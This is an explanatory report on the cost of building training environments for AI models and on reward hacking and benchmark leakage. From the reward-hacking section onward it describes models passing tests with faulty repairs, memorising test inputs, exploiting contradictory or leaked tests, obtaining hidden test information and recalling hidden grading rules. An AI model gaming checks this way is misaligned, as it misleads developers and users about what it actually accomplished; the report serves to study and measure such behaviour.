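Developers needed enough storage for software tasks before they could run them on this scale. SWE-bench takes its bugs from the real histories of many programs, and each bug belongs to a particular version with its own supporting software. Researchers therefore made a separate container image, a stored copy of everything in the container, for each of its 2,294 tasks. According to *SWE-smith* (2025), downloading them all takes 1.2 terabytes.

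SWE-smith reversed the procedure by installing a working program once and having a language model insert many different faults into it, so that many tasks could share an image. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives figures for the space this saves compared with SWE-Gym, an earlier training set that keeps one image per task. SWE-Mirror, a later set, shares images even more widely.

| Training set | Tasks | Storage | Storage per task |
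|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 295 GB | 6 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 100 GB | 1.7 MB |

Having a model insert bugs on purpose saves resources, but those bugs may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident. SWE-MiniSandbox avoids containers altogether, arguing that most projects, especially those in Python, need only a lightweight installation and some protection provided by the operating system.

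A large developer still has to move a great deal of data. In one week, DeepSeek used more than 130 terabytes of container images and other stored environments. Keeping copies on each machine doesn't help much, because a typical image serves only about three containers in a job. Programs read only a small part of an image, between 4% and 13% in the samples that Huang and colleagues examined, so DeepSeek fetches each part only when a program needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, this cut the time to finish all the tasks from over 60 minutes to about 35.

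Building the tasks is now the larger expense. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for a Q&A that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2026. The prices the interviewees gave are far higher than the cost of automated methods.

| What the developer gets | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated task from a past software change | $1.90 | *Change2Task* |
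| Automated software environment | $19.66 | *daVinci-Env* |
| Commissioned task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Replica of a website | $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

A replica can support hundreds of tasks. If a $20,000 website serves 200 of them, it adds $100 to the cost of each.

In the automated projects, most of the money goes on running AI models. *daVinci-Env* estimates that GPUs accounted for $865,000 of its $891,000 construction cost, and storage for $13,000. Trial attempts and selecting tasks of suitable difficulty cost about $576,000 more. *Change2Task* compares building 900 tasks separately with building them on shared installations. Sharing cut the cost of computing and storage from $1,350 to $527 but raised the cost of automation and language models from $567 to $1,183, so it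 saved only $207 overall.

Commissioned tasks cost more partly because people have to design and check them. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main difficulty was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and one laboratory researcher complained that many website replicas were too buggy to use. A developer can also pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment. Exclusivity makes benchmark scores harder to compare, since only that developer's models will have trained on the environment.

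### Images without tools, and tools without images

People often run these two properties together because contest maths has both. But a task can need images, tools, both or neither.

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | An AIME problem | A software repair on SWE-bench |
| **Images** | A question about a diagram | A desktop task on OSWorld |

Website tasks can be presented as text or as images. WebArena, a benchmark set on simulated websites, can give the model the structure of each page as text. The model reads a list of links, buttons and boxes and chooses one by its label. OSWorld, which tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs, gives the model screenshots, so it has to find a button in the image and work out where to click. Both benchmarks need a running environment, so training on them takes more resources than training on maths, but a model can do well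 on the text version of a website without vision.

Visual tasks with tools usually need a heavier environment as well. Huang and colleagues recommend virtual machines for tasks that involve operating a computer, because virtual machines reproduce more of a real computer than containers do. DeepSeek has run 800 small virtual machines on one computer, compared with four times as many containers. Tasks with a full graphical desktop need larger virtual machines, which use the most resources. The extra resources are needed to run the software, so a question about a printed diagram doesn't require them.

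Early scores on OSWorld were poor. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best system scored 42.5%, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. By then, the best models could complete about half of software tasks that take people an hour.

Developers had trained models much more on maths and code than on using a mouse, which could explain the poor results. The models may also have misread the screen, or read it correctly but clicked in the wrong place. Or they may have lost track of the task after several steps, a problem unrelated to images.

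A researcher could separate some of these causes by giving a model the same tasks in three forms. In the first, the model gets the page structure as text. In the second, it gets a screenshot with numbered buttons and replies with the number of the button to click. In the third, it gets the screenshot without numbers and must give the position of each click. A model that fails only in the third form has trouble with pointing. One that fails in both screenshot forms but succeeds with text has trouble reading the screenshot, and one that fails in all three has a problem with the task itself.

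Even this test wouldn't show how much of the weakness came from a lack of training, because models learn to see and point, and a model that does these poorly may have had too little visual practice. To find out, a developer would have to give two copies of a model equal amounts of practice, one with text and one with screenshots, and measure how much of the gap closed. The 2025 OSWorld score isn't enough to tell, and a low score on a visual benchmark is weak evidence that a model can't learn a skill.

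### One benchmark, several scores

Images and tools also affect scores directly, regardless of training. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic subjects, and some questions include images. Published rankings have used either the full set or only the text questions, with or without tools, so one model can have four different scores on the same exam.

Suppose that 15% of an exam's questions include an image. Model A can't read images and answers 40% of the text questions correctly, while model B answers 38% of both kinds. A leads by two points on the text questions, but it gets none of the image questions, so it scores 34% on the full set and trails B by four points. Both rankings are correct, but a table that compares A's text-only score with B's full-set score would rank A first, which is the wrong order for anyone who needs to ask about images.

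Tools can change what a question measures. A search engine can turn a test of remembering or working out an obscure fact into a test of finding a reliable page. A model that can run code no longer has to do long calculations itself. A search may also turn up the exam's answers, which is a form of cheating.

Guo and colleagues had a similar problem with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 71.5%, below the human experts, who had doctorates or were at that level. But the experts could use the web and R1 couldn't, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better under the same conditions. Guo and colleagues expected web access to raise R1's score substantially and possibly close the gap.

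### How far the cost has fallen

Tasks that need tools but no images have become much easier to obtain. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI models to build 1,535 environments in which a model works by typing commands. They had one model attempt a sample of these tasks and samples from nine other open collections. Attempts at their tasks averaged 52.8 turns, where one turn is a command or group of commands and the response. The averages for the other collections ranged from 3.9 to 15.6 turns, so the older tasks offer much less practice at sustained work.

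Zou and colleagues also avoided running a million attempts. They had a stronger model try each task twice, kept 2,852 of the attempts, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to imitate them. They report that this raised its score on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 14.2%. Imitation requires a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful to developers who are catching up than to those in the lead.

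Their results on another benchmark, AutomationBench, show why long tasks need careful scoring. The share of tasks that the model completed rose by 11.7%, but its partial score, which gives credit for the finished parts of an unfinished task, rose by 23.3%. A model that always completes only nine parts of a ten-part task gets a partial score of 90% but 0% for full completion. Partial credit shows gradual improvement better, while full completion comes closer to what an employer would want to know. A comparison between two models has to use the same measure for both.

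Large developers are also automating the construction of training environments. At DeepSeek, an AI agent can set up a task inside a sandbox and save the disk, so that other models can practise on the copy. Huang and colleagues say building enough environments by hand would be impractical. Automated construction can produce visual tasks too, but someone still has to supply a working program with a realistic screen. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected strong growth in training for office work, such as filing expenses or updating customer records. Models can do some of this work through direct connections to the software, without looking at a screen, so developers have a reason to train them on the text version first.

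Attempts can still be expensive in cheaper environments, because models' transcripts are getting longer. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI estimate that they are growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer who halves the cost of running a container will save less than the extra tokens add. Contest maths is still cheaper to train on, but by 2026 the fact that a task needed a command line was no longer a good reason to assume that a model had had little practice at it.

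## Resistance to reward hacking

According to the 2025 comment, another advantage of contest maths as a training task is that the model can't get its reward by cheating. Reward hacking means earning reward from the verifier without doing what the task's designers intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that passes the tests but leaves the fault in place. "Cheating" suggests intent, but hacking can also begin by accident. If an attempt passes for the wrong reason, training makes similar attempts more likely, whatever led the model to produce it.

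### How training strengthens a cheat

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as any wrong response that the verifier accepts. Training with verifiable rewards raises the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and a hack counts as much toward that share as a correct answer.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task. Five solve the task, five cheat in ways the verifier accepts, and 90 fail. Under the advantage rule that DeepSeek used for R1, each of the ten accepted attempts gets an advantage of +3, so half of the reinforcement goes to cheating.

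If honest solving and cheating were equally easy to learn, they would grow together, and the model would end up passing nearly every time while actually solving the task about half the time. But cheating is often easier to learn, because one trick may work on many tasks, whereas an honest repair has to suit the particular fault. Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of honest solutions by 1.2 and the weight of cheats by 1.5, and leaves the weight of failures unchanged. Dividing each weight by the total gives the model's new mix of attempts.

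| Rounds of training | Honest successes | Accepted cheats | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 36% |
| 10 | 8% | 70% | 78% |
| 20 | 1% | 98% | 99% |

The pass rate rises throughout, but honest successes rise a little at first and then fall as cheats replace them. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the model was mastering the task.

The growth rates in this example are invented, but Moya and colleagues got a similar result with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. The researchers first trained the model on examples that were 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers the verifier would reject.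 After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Few real tasks make hacking this easy, since the researchers had planted the hint and taught the model to copy it.

They also worked out when the hacked share of accepted answers, q, will grow. In their simplified model of training, it grows when

(h − c) · (c − r) + q |h − c|² > 0

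Here c, h and r are the directions in which moving the model's parameters makes correct, hacked and rejected answers more likely. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacking tends to reinforce itself. The first term depends on whether the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. If they instead favour correct answers over hacks strongly enough, the hacked share shrinks.

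A task can therefore be useful for training even if a few hacks get through. In the team's simulations, correctness rose along with reward when hacks made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, the share in the example above, it fell from the beginning.

Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter in practice. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts. In one, training is robust to the errors, and any hacking comes from habits the model already had. In the other, training amplifies even a trace of hacking. Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of error. Random errors don't reward any particular habit, but a verifier that always accepts the same wrong answer rewards one the model can learn. A learned hack can also spread between tasks. *SimHack* (2026) ranks programming problems by how much rewarding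 a hack on one increases hacking on the others. The three highest-ranked problems were quite different, but the sample attempts at all three used shortcuts or hardcoded results.

The record of training looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so more logging won't reveal the hacks. Moya and colleagues prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer. A developer training on a hackable task therefore needs an independent check in addition to the automatic grader. When the team audited a quarter of the accepted answers in the digit task and used the results to correct the training, the model reached 95.2% correctness.

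### Whether a model can cheat at contest maths

The simplest way to earn reward without solving a problem is to guess. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right 1 time in 4. AIME answers are whole numbers from 000 to 999, so a random guess is right 1 time in 1,000.

| | Four-option question | AIME problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one guess is right | 25% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one lucky guess in eight | 90% | 0.8% |
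| Share of rewards that go to guesses, if the model solves the problem in 5% of attempts and guesses in the rest | 83% | 2% |

On multiple-choice questions with four options, most of the reinforcement would go to whatever the model happened to write before a lucky guess. Random guesses rarely succeed on the AIME, but a model that can narrow the answer to 20 plausible values has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing correctly.

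*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explains how the Kimi team dealt with guessing. They excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions because a model can satisfy the verifier on these with incorrect reasoning. A proof question states its conclusion, so reaching it doesn't show that the steps are valid. For other questions, the team had a model guess the answer without writing any reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. Under that rule, random guessing would remove about 90% of four-option questions and under 1% of AIME problems. The team reports that eight guesses were enough to remove most of the easily hacked questions.

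These filters don't catch a model that works towards the answer by an invalid method. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions that replace the essential reasoning with a shortcut, such as trying numbers until one fits or extending a pattern from a few cases. They collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to maths, physics and chemistry problems, taken from contests and Humanity's Last Exam. A panel of AI judges, calibrated against experts' verdicts, checked the solutions for shortcuts. In maths, the judges flagged 38.3% of solutions to contest problems and 41.3% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions, compared with 0.5% of those to easy problems in a separate set. Across the three subjects, they flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model.

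The panel of judges agreed with the experts only about 75% of the time. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found, but it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had passed. At those error rates, the panel would undercount shortcuts only where more than about 30% of solutions used them, so some of the smaller figures could be too high.

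Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack is also broader than the usual idea of cheating. In one of their examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, then tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. The method is fine for someone who only wants the primes, because a number has only one set of prime factors and a matching product therefore proves the answer correct. But the score would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of skill in number theory.

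The judges flagged 42% of solutions to the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 16% of those on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest the difference arises because models can search for whole numbers more easily than for formulas, though they don't claim to have shown this. ByteDance and Tsinghua made checking more reliable by rewriting maths problems to have whole-number answers. If Ren and colleagues are right, this could also have made some problems easier to solve by trial and error.

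Reinforcement learning can teach a model to take shortcuts when the verifier checks too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier only checks that the rule gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

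GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with verifiable rewards, often took the shortcut, while older models without that training, such as GPT-4o, never did. All the models together took 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when allowed more reasoning, with 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. The copy trained with the usual verifier increasingly gave answers that passed the original check but failed the renamed one. With the stricter verifier, this gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the usual verifier caused the behavior, although the researchers tested only one type of puzzle.

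A model can also fool a verifier through the format of its response, especially when a language model does the grading. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, grading models have accepted responses that contain only non-word symbols or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning. A program that compares two whole numbers doesn't have this weakness, as long as it extracts the right number from the response.

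The commenter's claim therefore holds for contest maths only in a limited sense. If the answer key is right and the answers are hard to guess, a model can rarely earn reward without finding the right answer. But it can still earn reward when it reaches that answer through bad reasoning, and training will strengthen that reasoning.

### Tests that stand in for the goal

In software tasks, even a final program that passes its tests may be wrong, because the tests cover only some of the situations in which people will use it.

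Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how many faulty repairs pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench. They collected 11,041 passing repairs from the 30 highest-scoring agents, each a model with its own harness, and then strengthened the tests in two stages. First, they had a language model write tests for code that a repair affected but the existing tests never ran. Next, they generated plausible but wrong repairs that passed the current tests, and wrote new tests to catch them.

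The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the repairs, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. All 30 agents changed rank, and one climbed from 25th to 14th. Agents lost about 14.6 points on average, but the ranking changed because some lost much more than others.

Most of the rejected repairs look like ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 100, 46 had faulty logic and 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones. The rest mixed up types of data or failed on extreme values. One task required the program to convert a password to text before passing it on, and 25 repairs left this out because the original test used only passwords that were already text. These repairs may not be attempts to cheat, but a verifier with the same tests would still reward them during training, so a model could learn to fix only the main case.

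Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, on which the top agent scored only 45.89%. They found gaps in the tests for 64.7% of those tasks, compared with 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Developers can look for such gaps before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, a software-testing method in which a program feeds it many varied inputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. A software task needs this kind of work on its tests to resist hacking, while an AIME problem needs only a correct answer key.

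### Benchmarks built to expose hacking

A longer program gives an agent more ways to pass the tests without meeting the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write 30 large programs, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see a description of the program and tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the features in combination. For a database, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping records separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

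Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gaps rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

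Some agents clearly cheated, including one whose 2,900-line "compiler" had memorised the test inputs. But combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that tries honestly and fails will also show a gap. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how often agents cheat, though it is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

Researchers can separate cheating from lack of skill by planting a shortcut that an agent is free to ignore. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built three data-analysis tasks in which an agent tries to improve predictions on a public test set. In two, overlaps between the training and test data let the agent look up results it was supposed to predict. In the third, the results were random, so real improvement was impossible. Shortcuts raised the public score but gave no advantage on a hidden dataset.

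AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks with overlapping data, and 16.3% on the one with random results. Half of the runs included a rule against such shortcuts, which reduced the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The runs with the rule are the fairer test, because an agent told only to raise a public score might reasonably use any pattern in the data.

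Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. But more than half of Kimi K2.5's runs recorded no experiments, which left few chances to cheat. In the runs that did, its rate was 46.8%, not far below GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions, and tells models to follow the instructions. No honest solution can pass, so any pass shows that the model broke the rules. *ImpossibleBench* tested models from 2025 and let them see and edit the tests, which the original benchmarks don't allow.

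In the version that changed a single expected result, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench tasks. Models had a full set of tools and many files to work with on SWE-bench, but no tools on LiveCodeBench. This fits the 2025 comment, since a model without tools has fewer ways to interfere with the grading, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

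The wording of the instructions also mattered. On a LiveCodeBench version with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under loose instructions, but on only 1% when instructed to stop and report any faulty test. The strict wording gave the model an alternative to cheating, which may be why it worked so much better than the rule in BaitBench. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks because the models could no longer learn from the tests they had failed.

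### Two opposite effects on scores

A developer that knows a task is easy to hack can leave it out of training, as the Kimi team did with guessable questions. Its model gets less practice at that kind of task, so a benchmark score may understate what the model could have learned. Another developer may train on the task anyway, and its model may learn to pass weak tests. If the benchmark's tests have similar weaknesses, the score will be too high.

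Suppose developer A excludes software tasks with weak tests from training, and its model correctly solves 50% of a benchmark. Developer B trains on those tasks, and its model correctly solves 45% and passes the verifier on another 15% with faulty work. The benchmark puts B ahead, 60% to 50%, although A's model solves more of the tasks. Stronger tests would correct B's score, but the scores still wouldn't show what A's model could have learned with more training.

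Ren and colleagues' results show how much a ranking can depend on such differences. GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers, at 48.1%, followed by Kimi-K3 at 46.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.0%. After the team removed the flagged solutions, Kimi-K3 led with 41.7%, followed by Gemini at 40.4% and GPT-5.5 at 38.0%. But the grading method probably favoured Gemini. It was one of the three judges and couldn't grade its own work, so both other judges had to agree to flag one of its solutions, while any two of the three could flag one from Kimi-K3 or GPT-5.5.

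It isn't clear whether stronger models hack less. Weaker models took more shortcuts in Ren and colleagues' study and had larger gaps on SpecBench. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more often, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The tests may be measuring different things. A weak model is more likely to get stuck and guess, or to write a program whose parts don't work together, while getting past a contradictory test can take some skill. Across successive versions of Claude Opus, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8. A correction for hacking that fits one model may therefore be wrong for the next.

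### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, for instance, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

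*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR's staff look for reward hacking. They use language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. They normally count cheating as failure.

A model's success rate can vary greatly depending on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if testers discard them. METR's time horizons depend on these success rates, and the three methods gave very different results for Sol.

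| Treatment of cheating | Example above | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method makes a different assumption about what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes Sol couldn't solve those tasks, so the result is too low if it cheated on some that it could have solved. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it never did. Discarding them assumes Sol would have done as well on the discarded attempts as on the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps to explain why the interval is so wide.

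Sol's place among other models depends on the same choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR had put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so a result of over 270 hours would put Sol far ahead. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the two higher figures for Sol would be unreliable even without the cheating.

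METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. Those scores are a useful check only if the people who produced them also looked for cheating and decided how to count it. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

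## Recall, narrow skill and general skill

Suppose a model scores 40% on a contest maths benchmark, trains on maths problems, and then scores 70%. Even if the verifier is accurate and the model never cheats, the rise has three possible explanations. The model may recall test items, because the questions and answers were in its training data. It may have gained a narrow skill, which works on new problems of the same kind but on little else. Or it may have gained a general skill, which also helps with tasks unlike those it trained on.

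All three explanations fit the benchmark score, so a researcher has to give the model other tests to tell them apart. The figures below are invented and assume the model scored 40% on every test before training.

| Test after training | Recall | Narrow skill | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| New contest problems, equally hard | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Physics problems and planning tasks | 40% | 40% | 60% |

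Real gains usually come from a mixture of recall, narrow skill and general skill. If a model gained 30 points on the original benchmark, 20 on new contest problems and 5 on other tasks, recall could account for about 10 of the 30 points. That estimate depends on the new problems being as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange.

Recall requires test leakage, whereas targeted training can produce narrow or general skill without it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage from targeted training by the evidence each leaves. After targeted training, a model scores well on the benchmark but worse on altered or newly written versions of it. A model that has trained on the test itself can sometimes write out test items that were not in its prompt.

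### Test items in base models

Qin and colleagues looked for leaked items in four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. A base model continues whatever text it receives. To test one, researchers usually give it a few solved examples followed by a test question. The model answers and then tends to keep writing more questions in the same format until the testing software stops it.

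The team removed the cut-off and let each model keep writing up to a length limit. They then compared the extra questions the models wrote with the benchmark's test set, excluding the question they had asked and the solved examples in the prompt. A model may invent a harmless question, but a word-for-word match with a test item is hard to explain unless that item was in the training data.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced many such matches. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, it wrote the next four in order, with the benchmark's own solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". After answering a question from OpenBookQA, a school science quiz, it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched test items completely.

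To count as a match, the model had to reproduce the whole question, all its answer options or any accompanying passage, and the reference answer within one item. The team ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. On HumanEval, a different program that also solved the problem didn't count. Some earlier methods checked whether a model could finish a question from its first half, which a model that hadn't seen the question could more easily do by guessing.

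The team tested 20 benchmarks, including these six:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main, graduate science | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
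| MATH-500, contest maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A zero doesn't prove that a benchmark stayed out of the training data, because a model may have been trained on an item and still not reproduce it. A match can also occur without leakage. WinoGrande, another of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can infer the other. All four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, and Qin and colleagues don't count those matches as evidence of leakage.

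The results don't show that Baidu put the tests in ERNIE's training data on purpose. Public websites hold copies of these benchmarks, so a developer that collects web text will gather some of them unless it filters them out. ERNIE often reproduced items in test-set order, which suggests that its training data included copies of whole test files. HumanEval and GSM8K consist of short text with stored answers, which makes them easy both to copy into a training set and to imitate.

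### What the Anti-Hack score measures

To estimate how much a score owes to leaked items, Qin and colleagues recalculated it with every leaked item marked wrong. They call the result an Anti-Hack score:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to items not found to have leaked / all items

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and 38 of those 90 had leaked, its Anti-Hack score is 52%. When scores were averaged over the 20 benchmarks, this adjustment moved ERNIE from first place to last.

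| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

About half a point of each model's loss comes from WinoGrande, where the matches probably have an innocent explanation. ERNIE also comes last under two looser matching rules, one of which requires only the question to match.

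ERNIE's last place doesn't make it the weakest of the four, because a leaked question earns no credit in the Anti-Hack score even if the model could have solved it unaided. A model with many leaked questions is therefore certain to score badly. A gentler correction, possible with the published figures, is to leave out the leaked questions. On GSM8K, ERNIE answered between 86% and 87% of the remaining questions correctly, not far below its overall 91%. On GPQA-Main, which is much harder, it answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others, so recall probably helped it a good deal there. Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE would score about 84% on the remaining questions and still come first.

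That correction is probably too generous, because the strict rule misses some leaked items. On HumanEval+, which has the same questions as HumanEval but more thorough tests, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% together with the reference code, so the strict rule counts nearly all of them as clean. ERNIE therefore ranks first or last depending on the correction, and only new questions of similar difficulty could show its true rank.

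### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Leakage can also happen after pretraining. Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, grades each task with tests that the model isn't supposed to see. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Schaeffer and Räuker, 2026), a report for R40 Research that has not been peer reviewed, examined a new model from Moonshot AI. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts the model stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this.

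Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, and K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. This is stronger evidence of recall than the model stating the rule correctly. A model might guess a sensible requirement when the instructions leave it open, but guessing doesn't explain why it would keep applying that requirement when the file contradicts it.

Qin and colleagues repeated the search for hidden rules on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. In one version, the models solved the tasks normally. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the models' reasoning to get the models to continue by listing their instructions. An AI judge then looked for rules the models could not have read in the task.

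| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A model could come close by using the standard choir ranges in harmony textbooks. Kimi K3's match rate gives a rough idea of how often such guesses, or mistakes by the judge, produce a match. K3.1 Pro's match rate was more than five times as high in the second test, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

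The leak probably occurred after pretraining. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the two models share the same pretraining.

It is harder to say how much the leak raised K3.1 Pro's score. *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Russian-language news report from kv.by, gives Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 13% for Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on about 14% of tasks while solving them. Even if recall turned all of those tasks from failures into successes, it would explain only about 14 points of the 53-point gap. But a model can use a rule without stating it, and K3.1 Pro could list hidden rules for about half the tasks, so recall could explain much more of the gap.

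### Random rewards and Qwen's maths scores

Leakage can mislead researchers about training methods as well as about models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 contest-style problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about maths, so the model can't have learned any new maths from them.

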